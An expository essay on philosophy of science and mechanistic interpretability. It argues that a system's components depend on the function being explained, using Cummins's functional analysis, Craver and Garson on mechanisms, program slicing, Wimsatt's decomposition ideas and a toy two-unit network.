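# How the function being explained determines which parts of a system count as components

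## Systems, functions and components

A component of a system is a part that contributes to something the system does. Brains, cells, microchips, computer programs and artificial neural networks all do many things, and a part that matters for one of them may be irrelevant to another. In an example from *The requirements of mechanistic explanation*, the engine, accelerator and fuel tank help to explain how a car accelerates, while the mud-flaps and windscreen wipers do not, though they are also parts of the car. If the question is instead how the driver can see in the rain, the wipers count as components and the fuel tank is largely irrelevant.

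A system's components depend, at least partly, on which of its behaviours one wants to explain. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1970s about how strong this dependence is, and about whether it is a fact about systems or about the people who study them. Neuroscientists face the same questions when they try to work out what a brain area is for, as do researchers who study how language models work internally. Much of the argument depends on a few terms whose everyday meanings are loose enough to cause confusion.

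### The basic terms

A system is any whole whose parts affect one another. The function to be explained is the one behaviour or capacity of that whole that an explanation sets out to account for. "One" matters here. The roundworm *C. elegans* crawls, feeds, lays eggs and backs up when something touches its head, and each of these needs its own explanation. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, insist that "there is no mechanism of the worm", only mechanisms of the things the worm does. (In ordinary speech "function" also covers what a single part does, as in "the function of the kidney". To keep the two apart, what a part contributes will go by the name of its role.)

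A mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organised so that they produce a given behaviour. This is close to the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), which philosophers in the field have broadly adopted. When the worm retreats from a touch, sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, other neurons carry the signal to the motor neurons, and muscles contract.

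The activities count as much as the things that carry them out. Kaiser's *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* gives the example of a muscle fibre, which contains an internal store of calcium. The store belongs to the mechanism of contraction because it releases calcium when the nerve signal arrives. It can be idle the rest of the time, but it would not be a component if it never did anything during a contraction. The way the parts are organised also matters. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts a sandpile with a mantle clock. The mass of the pile is the sum of the masses of its grains, and any grain could trade places with any other, but the clock would no longer be a clock if its parts were shuffled.

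A decomposition divides a system into parts and explains how those parts jointly produce the system's behaviour. A list of parts alone does not do this. The essay *Parts and wholes* gives the example of a dog, Spike, who could be divided into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections of about equal length. This division does not help explain how Spike runs or digests his dinner. The four sections are pieces, a piece being any portion of a system, however arbitrarily cut. A component is a part that contributes to the function being explained, and most pieces of most systems are not components. Less arbitrary parts can also be mere pieces. A car's wipers, for example, do not contribute to its acceleration, so they are not components when that is the function being explained.

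### Taking a system apart

Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation*, describe two ways to decompose a system, structural and functional. In structural decomposition, one starts with the parts that can be told apart physically. In functional decomposition, one starts with the behaviour of the whole system and works out which smaller operations would together produce it.

Their main example is cellular respiration, by which cells harvest the energy in food. Dividing respiration by what happens gives three major stages: glycolysis, the citric acid cycle, and electron transport coupled with oxidative phosphorylation. Dividing the cell by structure gives a cytoplasm and, within it, mitochondria, each with an inner membrane that folds into its interior. Electron microscopists saw those folds several years before anyone recognised what they were for. Researchers eventually matched each stage to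 a structure. Glycolysis takes place in the cytoplasm, the citric acid cycle in the interior of the mitochondrion, and the last stage in the folds.

When the division of a system into parts matches the division of its function into operations, each supports the other. Either may be in doubt if they don't match. As late as 1949, the biologists Albert Claude and George Palade argued that the Golgi apparatus, which microscopists had been reporting since the nineteenth century, was an artefact of the stains. Palade later showed that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where they collect in small packets for secretion. Serious doubts about the structure's existence ended once it was known to have a function.

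Structures and operations need not correspond one to one. An operation may require several structures, and the same structure may contribute to more than one operation. Bechtel and Abrahamsen stress that most ways of physically dividing a system produce parts that perform no operation at all.

The obvious way to find out whether a part is a component is to ablate it, which means removing it or setting its output to zero, and see what changes. An experimenter might destroy the worm's ALML neuron, one of its touch sensors, then tap the worm on the head and see whether it still backs up. Craver and colleagues describe two other experiments alongside this one: stimulating the neuron directly to see whether the worm retreats without a touch, and tapping the head while recording from the neuron. Ablation tests whether the touch can cause the retreat without the neuron, stimulation tests whether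 the neuron can cause it, and recording tests whether the touch drives the neuron. The case for calling the neuron a component is strong when all three results agree, provided that the neuron's activity is of the same kind and strength in each experiment.

Ablation alone can show that a part matters to a behaviour but leave open what the part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first causal relevance and the second causal role. Sometimes even relevance is hard to establish. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing immediately gets worse, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing gets worse for a while and then recovers. Sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect reflects how the rest of the brain reacts as well as what the region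 does.

### Neural networks, briefly

An artificial neural network turns numbers into other numbers through many small steps, and training, rather than a programmer, sets their details. Its smallest working element is the unit, or neuron, which typically multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the total. A layer is one stage of the computation, and its results feed later stages.

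Most language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the two kinds of machinery in a transformer layer. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give the various positions and brings over a weighted mixture of their information. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block applies the same nonlinear transformation to the numbers at each position separately. Heads and blocks both add their results to a running list of numbers at each position, so at any depth the list is the original input plus everything earlier heads and blocks have added.

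A circuit is a small subset of these parts and their connections that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour. Barez and colleagues explain that in one common line of work, researchers define the behaviour by a dataset of queries that exercise it, and they judge the circuit successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. The dataset specifies the function to be explained, as "accelerating" did for the car.

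Units, heads and blocks are structural parts. They are visible in the network's design, as the membrane folds were under the microscope, but they may not be the right parts for explaining a given behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that these parts often don't correspond to any clear role. One reason is that a single unit may respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Another has to do with the unit's location. An MLP block applies the nonlinear rule to each unit's value separately, which gives some reason to treat that unit as a distinct part. In the running list, no operation singles out individual entries, and a particular mixture of many entries may carry the information.

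### Two units and three readouts

A very small network shows how this can happen. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and has two units, with no nonlinear rule:

h1 = x1 + x2

h2 = x1 − x2

Three readouts, that is, final steps that turn the values of the units into an output, use these units in different ways:

A = h1

B = (h1 + h2) / 2

C = h1 × h2

Readout A gives the sum of the two inputs. In B, the x2 in one unit cancels the −x2 in the other, and half of what remains is x1, so B returns the first input. C multiplies the sum by the difference, which gives x1² − x2². The units compute the same thing in all three cases, and only the function to be explained changes.

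When the inputs are 3 and 1, the units hold 4 and 2. The table gives the three outputs with the network intact, with each unit zeroed in turn, and with h1 raised by one and h2 lowered by one.

| Readout | Intact | h2 zeroed | h1 zeroed | h1 up by 1, h2 down by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sum) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| B (first number) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C (difference of squares) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Zeroing h1 eliminates readout A, while zeroing h2 doesn't change it. For this function, the network has one component, h1, and h2 is only a piece.

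Zeroing either unit lowers the output of both B and C, so recording only whether each ablation lowers the output would show that both readouts need both units. The size of the drop only hints that the cases differ. B loses 1 and 2, which add up to its full output of 3, while C loses all 8 either way. But another readout could give 8 whenever h1 + h2 is at least 6, and 0 otherwise. For the inputs 3 and 1, it gives 8 intact and 0 after either ablation, as C does, but it depends only on the total of the two units, as B does. Ablation at this input therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

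Setting h2 to zero leaves the units holding 4 and 0, the same values they would hold if the inputs were 2 and 2. The outputs in that column are the right answers for those inputs: a sum of 4, a first number of 2, and a difference of squares of 0. So the ablation puts the network into the state that belongs to a different pair of numbers, rather than subtracting h2's share of the answer.

To establish a part's role as well as its relevance, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what the part supposedly does and then looking for an intervention where rival accounts predict different results. The last column of the table shows one, which raises h1 and lowers h2 by the same amount. If B depends only on the total of the two units, it should not change. The units now hold 5 and 1, and B is still 3, but C falls from 8 to 5. This is because inputs of 3 and 2 would produce the values 5 and 1, so the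 intervention has in effect changed the second input but not the first.

One can hold C steady as well, by doubling h1 and halving h2, so is its case really so different? It is, because the trade in B runs at the same rate whatever values the units hold. One fixed mixture of the units, h1 + h2, carries everything B depends on, and the opposite mixture, h1 − h2, is idle. For C no fixed mixture is idle. Raising h1 by one adds 2 to C when h2 is 2, and adds 50 when h2 is 50. To explain C one needs both units, as separate factors in a multiplication. (At least, one does for this network. Another could reach the same outputs by squaring each input and subtracting, with different parts.)

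### Four things that change with the function

It would be easy to say that the three functions have "different components" and leave it there, but that phrase runs together four differences.

The plainest is which parts get in. Unit h2 is out for A, and in for B and C.

The function being explained also determines how units are grouped into components. B and C use the same two units, but for B the units jointly carry one quantity and form a single component, while for C they form two.

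Grouping units into a component does not settle where the component's boundary lies, as B shows. Two units can hold two independent numbers, here the total h1 + h2, which is twice x1, and the difference h1 − h2, which is twice x2. B uses only the total, so drawing the boundary around both units whole would wrongly count the difference as part of the machinery for returning the total. The boundary of B's component therefore runs through both units, where no structural division of the network would have put it. For A and C, the boundaries happen to coincide with the edges of the units.

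Finally, the same part can play different roles in different functions. Unit h1 is involved in all three functions, and for the inputs 3 and 1 its value is always 4. For A, that 4 is the answer. For B, it combines the first number with the second, and h2 is needed to cancel the second. For C, it determines how much the output changes when h2 increases by 1. A part's role can change even when the components and their boundaries stay the same. A readout that divided h1 by h2 would have the same two components as C, but h2 would reduce the output instead of increasing it.

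## How the function to be explained selects the components

In the two-unit network, h2 was a component when the readout gave the first number and a mere piece when it gave the sum. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, worked out the general form of how a part's status depends on the function being explained, while asking what biologists mean when they say that an organ has a function.

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, writing around 1960, took such statements to explain why the organ is there. On this view, vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate the blood. Cummins thought this explanation could not work, because something other than a heart can move the blood, such as an artificial pump. Similarly, a left kidney has a function even though it isn't necessary when the right one works. Cummins concluded that the heart instead helps to explain how a body with a heart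 moves its blood.

On this view, a part's function is relative to an explanation of something the whole can do. Cummins's plainest example is an assembly line, where a worker can do many things and the worker's function is whichever of them one cites to explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, a skill that is irrelevant to one may be the worker's function with respect to another.

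### The formula

Cummins put this into a formula, in which φ (phi) and ψ (psi) stand for things that a part or a system can do:

A part x functions as a φ in a system s, relative to an analytic account A of s's capacity to ψ, if and only if x can φ in s and A appropriately and adequately explains how s can ψ partly by citing x's capacity to φ in s.

The function to be explained is ψ, a capacity of the whole system s. The account A breaks ψ down into simpler capacities and shows how exercising them in an organised way amounts to ψ-ing, much as a flow chart breaks a job into steps. One of the things whose capacities A cites is x, and φ is what x contributes, or its role, which philosophers call its causal-role function.

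In the standard example, the system s is the circulatory system, and the capacity ψ is delivering oxygen and nutrients to the tissues. The analysis A describes how the heart, vessels and valves do this together. The component x is the heart, and its function φ is pumping.

A component's role is relative to an account of a capacity, not just to the capacity itself. Cummins illustrates this with stirring, which does different things in different recipes, and even at different points in the same recipe. Saying that stirring keeps the mixture from sticking to the pot assumes a particular recipe.

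People seldom mention the account, because it is usually obvious. "The heart functions as a pump" sounds right without any context, while "the heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong. Cummins says this is because circulation is the familiar capacity, the one everyone has in mind when they talk about hearts. But if the capacity to be explained is a doctor's ability to detect heart trouble with a stethoscope, the heart's contribution is the noise, and the pumping matters only because it produces that noise.

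The words "appropriately and adequately" are there partly to rule out pointless analyses. Cummins imagines one in which every part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, the sounds add up to a general circulatory noise, and the heart supplies the throb. This is presumably true, but talking about functions here adds little, because the parts do the same sort of thing as the whole and their organisation hardly matters. An analysis is more worthwhile when the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity of the whole, differ more from it in kind, and need more organisation to produce it. Cummins admits that this is a matter of degree.

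### From capacities to mechanisms

As it stands, the formula can be applied without dividing a system into parts. Someone who knows nothing about cooking can bake a cake by following a recipe, and Cummins would explain this by analysing the capacity to bake into capacities to stir, pour and so on. All of these capacities belong to the whole cook, so the analysis identifies steps without identifying any components.

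Craver's *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy* (2001) closed this gap by restricting s to mechanisms. Each x is then a physical part, each φ is an activity of that part, and the account has to describe how the parts fit together in space and time. For example, the heart's size has to suit the vessels that join it, and blood has to go to the lungs and come back before it goes to the rest of the body. A part that is in the wrong place or acts too slowly cannot have the role, so anatomy and timing become evidence about roles.

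Craver also distinguishes what a part does by itself from what it contributes by doing so. The heart can be described as distributing oxygen, pumping blood through the circulatory system, expelling blood, or contracting. It could not distribute oxygen without oxygen in the blood, or pump blood around the body without suitably arranged vessels, but it can keep contracting for a while outside the body. The heart also makes noise and gives off heat. Neither helps to circulate the blood, though the noise may matter for diagnosis and the heat for regulating body temperature.

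This is why mechanists, philosophers who think that explaining something means describing its mechanism, hold that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something. Dewhurst and Isaac (2020), in *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, cite several mechanists who made this claim between 2000 and 2012, and give a reason for it. If any structured set of interacting parts counted as a mechanism, calling something a mechanism would mean almost nothing more than that it contains causes and effects. One needs a function to be explained, ψ, to separate the heart's muscle, which matters to circulation, from its colour, which doesn't. Some neural network researchers have adopted the same conception. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as finding a network's relevant components and how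 they interact to produce a phenomenon.

Dewhurst and Isaac illustrate the point with the history of theories about the heart. The ancient physician Galen thought that the heart moved clean blood past blood carrying waste, and that the lungs then expelled the waste. He therefore thought the wall down the middle of the heart was a filter. In the seventeenth century, William Harvey compared the heart to a pump, which let him identify what its muscles do.

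The example shows how an idea about function directs attention to some parts over others. Galen's choice of function led him to look for a filter in the heart's central wall. But this isn't a case of two equally good decompositions. The heart both thumps and pumps, so either can be its role, depending on ψ. The central wall of a healthy adult heart, however, lets no blood through, so it fails the condition that x can φ in s, whatever capacity one wants to explain.

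Findings about the parts can also change the description of the function. Dewhurst and Isaac describe a back-and-forth process in which a rough idea of what a system does leads to a sketch of the mechanism, and the sketch leads to a better description of its function.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that components depend on the function to be explained is short:

1. A component is a part that contributes to a capacity of the system.
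2. Whether a part contributes is relative to a capacity.
3. One system has several capacities, and different parts contribute to them.

It follows that which parts are components depends on which capacity one is explaining.

The premise that components are contributors is partly a definition of "component", and one could define the word differently. If any part with a clear physical boundary counted as a component, the kidney would be a component of the body whatever one was explaining. This usage is legitimate, but it doesn't distinguish the fuel tank from the windscreen wipers, which one must do to explain a car's acceleration.

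Broken parts are a harder case. A failed kidney filters nothing, so it seems not to be a component of the system that cleans the blood, yet a doctor would name it first in explaining what has gone wrong. Craver answers that one can recognise a kidney by its position, its connections to the renal artery and vein, its shape and its colour, and then assign it the role that kidneys generally have in systems of that type. This seems right, but it means that the function alone does not determine the components, because some parts have to be recognisable by their structure before anyone can assign them a role.

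A part must also be able to contribute to a function without being indispensable to it, or neither of two healthy kidneys would be a component. How much it must contribute is hard to say. Cummins remarks in a footnote that glial cells, the brain cells that are not neurons, are certainly part of the brain, but that there was some question whether they belong to the nervous system or are merely auxiliary to it. Mechanists usually try to settle such cases with experiments like those on the worm's touch neuron.

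Contribution is relative to a capacity, because whatever contributes must contribute to something, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. Manchester is north of London and south of Glasgow, whoever is looking at the map. In the same way, once someone has chosen a capacity ψ to explain, the facts determine whether the heart's thumping contributes to it. The choice of ψ affects only whether the heart's contraction counts as a contribution, and the heart contracts at the same rate whether anyone is asking about circulation or about stethoscopes.

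The remaining premise is that a system has several capacities and that different parts contribute to each. Philosophers have mostly disputed whether a system has several capacities, because they disagree about whether every effect that someone finds interesting counts as a capacity in the relevant sense.

### Garson's objection

Garson (2013), in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, argues that a part's function is not simply its contribution to whatever phenomenon interests a research community. Muscles contain receptors for acetylcholine, the chemical nerves use to make them contract. In myasthenia gravis, the immune system disrupts these receptors, causing paralysis. If researchers' interests determined function, those who study this disease could say that causing paralysis is a function of the receptors. Garson finds this unacceptable because the receptors are part of a mechanism for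 muscle contraction, and paralysis results when something stops that mechanism from working.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* includes an older complaint of the same kind. If a bit of dirt stuck in a pipe happens to act as a one-way valve, it would seem to have a function. Cummins's restriction on pointless analyses deals with the dirt well enough, since blocking the flow is hardly simpler than what the whole pipe does, but it doesn't deal with diseases. Garson points out that such a restriction might explain why a dropped vase does not have the function of falling, but not why the neural tube (the structure in an embryo that becomes the brain and spinal cord) does not have the function of producing birth defects.

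Garson proposes that a system is part of a mechanism for an activity only if that activity is its function, and he restricts what counts as a function. On this view, there are no mechanisms for diseases, only broken mechanisms for healthy activities. Part of the argument for this view is its economy. Anencephaly and spina bifida both occur when the neural tube fails to fold properly. A researcher who looks for a separate mechanism for each might never learn how the tube normally folds, but one who treats both as breakdowns of folding has to learn this, and may then be able to predict other defects from other ways folding could fail.

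Craver had already accepted the consequence Garson objects to, writing that heart disease and hardening of the arteries have mechanisms too. Many biologists also write about mechanisms for diseases. Garson replies that they are often using shorthand, and cites an article on how cancer destroys bone. The article describes the body's ordinary mechanism for breaking down bone, which the cancer has thrown off balance. Garson grants, though, that some genuine counterexamples probably exist.

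Someone who accepts Cummins's formula can concede that the receptor is not *for* paralysis, because the formula only gives the receptor a role relative to an account of how paralysis comes about. Such an account may still be useful to medicine. The things one has to cite also change with the question. An explanation of the paralysis has to mention the antibodies that attack the receptors, but an explanation of healthy contraction does not include them. Craver could call the antibodies components of the disease's mechanism, whereas Garson would call them the cause of a breakdown.

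Garson's objection is more damaging to a careless use of the word "function". If a part helps to explain an effect, it does not follow that producing that effect is the part's job.

### Selected-effect functions

The best-known proposal for restricting the notion of function is that a part's function is whatever the part was selected for. Pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals to survive and reproduce, which is why animals still have hearts. Thumping didn't help, so it is a side effect. Davies (2014), reviewing the collection *Functions*, describes Cummins's theory and one such historical theory, Larry Wright's, as the two that have dominated the debate. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* defends another historical definition. Dewhurst and Isaac note that some versions cover learning and technological design as well as evolution.

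Selected-effect functions have two advantages. They exclude paralysis as a function of acetylcholine receptors, because natural selection did not favour the receptors for causing it. They also allow that pumping is still the function of a heart that can no longer pump, because the heart's failure does not change its ancestry. In Cummins's formula a part must be able to φ, so a heart that cannot pump has lost its role, unless one follows Craver and assigns the role to hearts in general.

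Garson would also accept a theory that defines functions by their present contribution to fitness rather than by selection, as long as it puts real limits on what a function can be.

If functions depend on history, two physically identical systems with different pasts can have different functions. Dewhurst and Isaac observe that this is awkward for mechanists, who explain what a system does by how its parts are organised now. In a related complaint, Cummins argued that biologists would still want to explain how pigeons fly even if pigeons had plenty of food and no predators, so that flying no longer helped them survive. The wings would still be central to that explanation. To ask how something works, one must pick out something it can do, but that capacity need not have been useful.

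Cummins went further and argued that selection doesn't explain why organisms have the parts they have. His example is the contractile vacuole, a small organ that expels excess water from freshwater protozoa. Some marine protozoa have it too, although they tend to lose water rather than take in too much, and its presence almost certainly has the same explanation in both. Cummins wrote that selection can eliminate organisms with a bad genetic plan but cannot change the plan. McClamrock (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, replies that this misrepresents how evolutionary explanations use functions. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists need a notion of normal function, possibly one based on selection, even to explain how a body operates, although the function itself causes nothing.

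Even if the defenders of selected effects are right that only selected functions may take the place of ψ, much of the relativity remains, because an organ can have several selected functions. Garson himself mentions on his first page that the medulla, at the base of the brain, triggers the gag reflex "among other vital activities". The pancreas is a clearer case because one group of its cells makes digestive enzymes and another makes insulin. Both activities are useful enough for selection to have favoured them, but the enzyme-making cells are components for digestion and not for the control of blood sugar.

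One may also have to specify whose function is being explained. Some tumours respond to immune therapy by changing the proteins they produce, which makes the tumours harder to treat. Garson counts this change as functional for the tumour but not for the patient.

Selection, rather than the researcher, therefore determines which functions may be explained, and it leaves fewer of them. Which parts count as components still depends on which of these functions is being explained, because each has its own contributors.

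### Slicing a program

One can check whether a line of a computer program contributes to a function by going through the code, whereas an organ's contribution can always be disputed. Programmers often care about only some of what a program does. When one of its outputs is wrong, for instance, they ignore the code that has nothing to do with that output. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1981) starts from this observation and presents a method that does the same thing automatically.

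The user chooses a point in the program and one or more variables to watch there. This choice, called the slicing criterion, corresponds to the function to be explained. A slice is what remains of the program after deleting lines in a way that leaves the chosen variables with the same values at that point, for every input on which the original program stops.

*A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) uses a ten-line program that reads a number n and computes the sum and the product of the numbers from 1 to n. The table shows which lines each output needs.

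| Line | What it does | Needed for the sum | Needed for the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read n | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Set i to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Set the sum to 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Set the product to 1 | No | Yes |
| 5 | Repeat lines 6 to 8 while i is at most n | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Add i to the sum | Yes | No |
| 7 | Multiply the product by i | No | Yes |
| 8 | Add 1 to i | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | Print the sum | Yes | No |
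| 10 | Print the product | No | Yes |

To find the slice for the product, one works backwards from line 10. The product gets its value from lines 4 and 7. Line 7 uses i, which lines 2 and 8 set. Line 5 determines whether lines 7 and 8 run at all, and it depends on n, which comes from line 1. Nothing in this chain leads to lines 3, 6 or 9. (Weiser's own procedure also leaves out line 10, Tip notes, because printing a value doesn't change any variable.)

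For an input of 4, the full program prints the sum, 10, and the product, 24. Without lines 3, 6 and 9 it still prints 24, so those lines are mere pieces when the function being explained is computing the product. They are components when that function is computing the sum, in which case lines 4, 7 and 10 are the mere pieces. The remaining four lines, which read n, set up and advance the counter i, and run the loop, belong to both slices. Without line 8, for example, i would stay at 1, the loop would never end, and the program would print nothing.

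The programmer meant this program to compute both outputs, so neither is a side effect. Both would count as functions on a theory that ties functions to selection or design, but they have different components.

The program has other slices. The four shared lines are enough to compute the final value of i, and line 1 is enough for n. The user is free to choose the criterion, but a computer can then trace the influences without further reference to anyone's interests.

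But the whole program always satisfies the definition of a slice, so reproducing the behaviour is not enough to make every line in a slice a contributor. The slice should also be as small as possible. Weiser showed that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice, because no algorithm can tell in general whether two pieces of code compute the same thing. Tracing influences, as above, is an approximation that sometimes keeps too much, such as a line that sets x to x + 0. Tip also notes that there is not always a single smallest slice. If a program set i to 1 twice in a row, either line could be removed, but not both, as with the two kidneys.

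The criterion can also specify a range of inputs, along with a variable and a place in the program, which makes that range part of the function to be explained. Another of Tip's example programs counts from 1 to n, sets x to 18 at each odd number and to 17 at each even one, and finally prints x. Explaining the printed value for every possible n requires the whole program. Explaining only why it prints 17 when n is 2 doesn't require the line that sets x to 18, because the next pass through the loop overwrites that value.

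Weiser tested whether people divide programs this way too. Twenty-one experienced programmers each debugged three programs and then judged whether fragments, with the variable names changed, had appeared in them. They recognised the slice relevant to the bug in almost half the cases, even though its lines were scattered through the program. They recognised it not significantly less often than blocks of adjacent lines, and much more often than other scattered lines. They seem to have put the slice together in their heads while debugging.

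Slices of the same program can differ widely and still share many statements. In Weiser's first trials, with three slices of each program, the slices of a 380-line program averaged 100 lines, and those of a 60-line program averaged 20. Weiser also sliced a student-written compiler with about 500 executable statements on each of the 48 statements that produce output. The slices fell into seven groups, and slices from different groups mostly differed by more than 100 statements. But 115 statements, most of them from the part of the compiler that scans the source text, appeared in every substantial slice.

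A 15-line routine for multiplying matrices was at the other extreme, with almost every slice containing all 15 lines. Nearly every line affects the matrix product, so a slice could leave lines out only if it was taken for something trivial, such as the value of a loop counter. The premise that different capacities have different contributors therefore has to be tested for each system. It holds for the compiler, although many lines contribute to all of its capacities, but barely holds for the matrix routine, where changing the function leaves the components almost the same.

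## Decompositions that cross each other, and whether the parts are real

Every slice of a program is a selection of its lines, so it is easy to see which lines two slices share. An animal isn't already divided into units like this, and biologists who want to explain different things about it may divide it in different places. The parts from one division need not fit together with the parts from another.

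Sometimes the misfit between decompositions is slight. In *Functional Organization, Functional Analogy, and Functional Inference*, the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt (1997) gives the example of the peripheral capillaries, fine blood vessels that belong to two of a mammal's systems. In the circulatory system, they let food and oxygen through to the cells. In the system that controls body temperature, which also includes sweat pores, hair and the muscles that shiver, they widen and narrow to change how fast the body loses heat. A chart of the body's systems therefore has two paths from the capillaries up to the whole animal, so it isn't a tree, which would have exactly one path from each part. Wimsatt can remove the extra path by charting behaviours instead of objects, since widening and narrowing is a different behaviour from letting oxygen through. This doesn't always work, because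 a single behaviour can have more than one function.

Someone who studies circulation and someone who studies body heat can still agree about what a capillary is and where it ends. In other cases, the explanations divide the system into different parts.

### Levins, Kauffman and the search for parts

In 1970 the mathematical ecologist Richard Levins distinguished three kinds of complex system, and Wimsatt later began a paper with this distinction. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are statistics of the properties of its parts, such as their mean. In a composed system, such as an engineer's circuit, the arrangement of the parts also matters, but one can still learn everything about each part by studying it alone. Neither approach works for an evolved system, whose subsystems have evolved together and may not be separable. Levins wrote that it may be hard even to decide "what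 are the really relevant component subsystems".

Which kind a system belongs to depends partly on the question. Levins noted that the parts of an aggregate system may well interact physically, which matters for some problems but not for others. Wimsatt turned the idea into four tests. A property of the whole is aggregate if rearranging the parts doesn't change it, adding or removing parts changes only its amount, regrouping the parts makes no difference, and the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing it.

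A chain of four ideal amplifiers that multiply a signal by 2, 3, 4 and 5 multiplies it by 120, whatever their order. Wimsatt counts this total amplification as aggregate, although the amplifiers' effects multiply rather than add. But connecting some of them side by side makes the total depend on which amplifier goes where. Cutting the equipment more finely, straight through a resistor, produces pieces that do not work as the resistor did. The total amplification is therefore aggregate only for one way of dividing and arranging the equipment. Wimsatt finds very few properties that are aggregate however one divides the system, mainly conserved quantities such as momentum and net charge.

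As Wimsatt recalls, the biologist Stuart Kauffman also attended Levins's weekly seminar on complexity in Chicago in 1969. Kauffman (1971), in *Articulation of Parts Explanation in Biology and the Rational Search for them*, applied similar ideas to how biologists find parts. An organism does indefinitely many things, so a biologist has to settle on one description of what it is doing before looking for the parts responsible. The biologist uses that description to work out what sorts of parts would together produce the behaviour, then looks for real structures that match. A different description may lead to different parts, and the two sets need not map neatly onto each other.

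The human hand is a simple example. Most of the muscles that bend the fingers are in the forearm, so the mechanism for gripping extends past the wrist, while a list of the hand's bones would end at the wrist.

Kauffman argued that there can be a logic of discovery, against a popular view that hypotheses simply arrive, as the structure of benzene supposedly came to the chemist August Kekulé in a vision of a snake biting its tail. If Kauffman is right, it is useful that parts depend on a description, because a biologist with no idea what an organism is doing would have no reason to look for one kind of part rather than another.

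### Granite and fruit flies

Wimsatt's *Complexity and Organization* (1974) offers a way to measure how much different decompositions of the same object disagree. One divides the object into parts according to each of several theoretical perspectives, then compares the boundaries. The object is descriptively simple if the boundaries coincide, and its descriptive complexity increases as they diverge.

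A piece of granite is simple in this sense. Maps of its chemical composition, density, and thermal or electrical conductivity look much alike, because a grain of quartz differs from the feldspar next to it in most of these respects at once. Someone who has one map can therefore guess the others. But in a fruit fly, the boundaries between organs, types of cell, chemical reactions and the regions that guided its development cross one another. Nerve cells are found all over the body, for instance, and most organs contain several types of cell. Someone who knows only the fly's organs would have to start almost from scratch to map its chemistry.

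Mismatched decompositions are only a nuisance as long as we can use each one by itself. The problem is worse when parts in one decomposition causally affect parts in another, which Wimsatt calls interactional complexity.

A house can have one sort of complexity without the other. Someone studying its temperature divides it into rooms, while an electrician divides it into circuits, one of which may serve both the kitchen and the bedroom. The boundaries don't coincide, but if wood stoves heat the house, neither person needs the other's division. If the heaters are electric, a faulty kettle in the kitchen can trip a breaker and leave the bedroom cold. An account of the temperature that mentions only rooms, walls and doors can't explain why the bedroom got cold.

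Wimsatt built on an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in 1962 that complex systems are often nearly decomposable, meaning that things within a subsystem affect one another much more strongly than they affect anything outside it. Simon's example was a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Suppose the building has two rooms of two equal cubicles each and loses no heat. The cubicles start at 10 and 20 degrees in one room and 30 and 40 in the other. Before long, the first room is at about 15 degrees throughout and the second at about 35, though hardly any heat has crossed the wall between them. Much later, everything is at 25. One can therefore explain the first hour by treating each room separately, and the next few days by ignoring the cubicles and giving each room a single temperature.

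The period one wants to explain therefore affects which units are useful. Wimsatt gives a similar example from genetics. Egg and sperm cells inherit genes packaged in chromosomes. Suppose half the chromosomes in a population carry the gene variants A and B, and the other half carry a and b. Each variant then has a frequency of one half, so treating the genes as independent units predicts that a quarter of eggs and sperm will carry A with B. If the two genes are close together on the chromosome, the true figure for the next generation is almost half. But chromosomes exchange segments, and if nothing favours any combination, the figure falls towards a quarter over many generations. So one has to count chromosomes to predict the next generation, but counting genes is enough to predict the distant future.

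Near-decomposability groups parts into subsystems by how strongly they interact, whichever perspective the parts come from. Wimsatt's measure, interactional complexity, concerns whether those subsystems stay within one perspective. If the house has wood stoves, its thermal subsystems contain only thermal parts, but if it has electric heaters, a single tightly connected subsystem may include a bedroom, a breaker and a kettle. How often subsystems cross perspectives depends on how weak an interaction must be before one ignores it, so interactional complexity is always relative to a chosen tolerance.

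Simon remarked that someone who believes in principle that parts explain wholes may still be "a pragmatic holist". Wimsatt's two measures help explain why. If causes in one decomposition keep having effects in another, a biologist who expects the parts to explain everything still can't study one set of parts on its own.

Wimsatt also says that Kauffman treated the various perspectives as competing alternatives, whereas Wimsatt treated them as complementary slices of one system. Wimsatt's approach suggests that the fly has several sorts of real parts. But it is also compatible with a more sceptical view that the fly contains many causes and effects, and that talk of its components reflects what someone wants to know about it.

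### Craver's two commitments

Perspectivalism is the view that we assign functions from an explanatory standpoint and that they are not intrinsic to the system. Craver defended it in a 2013 chapter, *Functions and Mechanisms*, arguing that the world ultimately contains causal relations but no true functions. He has also defended levels of mechanisms as an account of how things are really built. For example, the heart is a component of the circulatory system, the ventricle is a component of the heart, and muscle cells are components of the ventricle.

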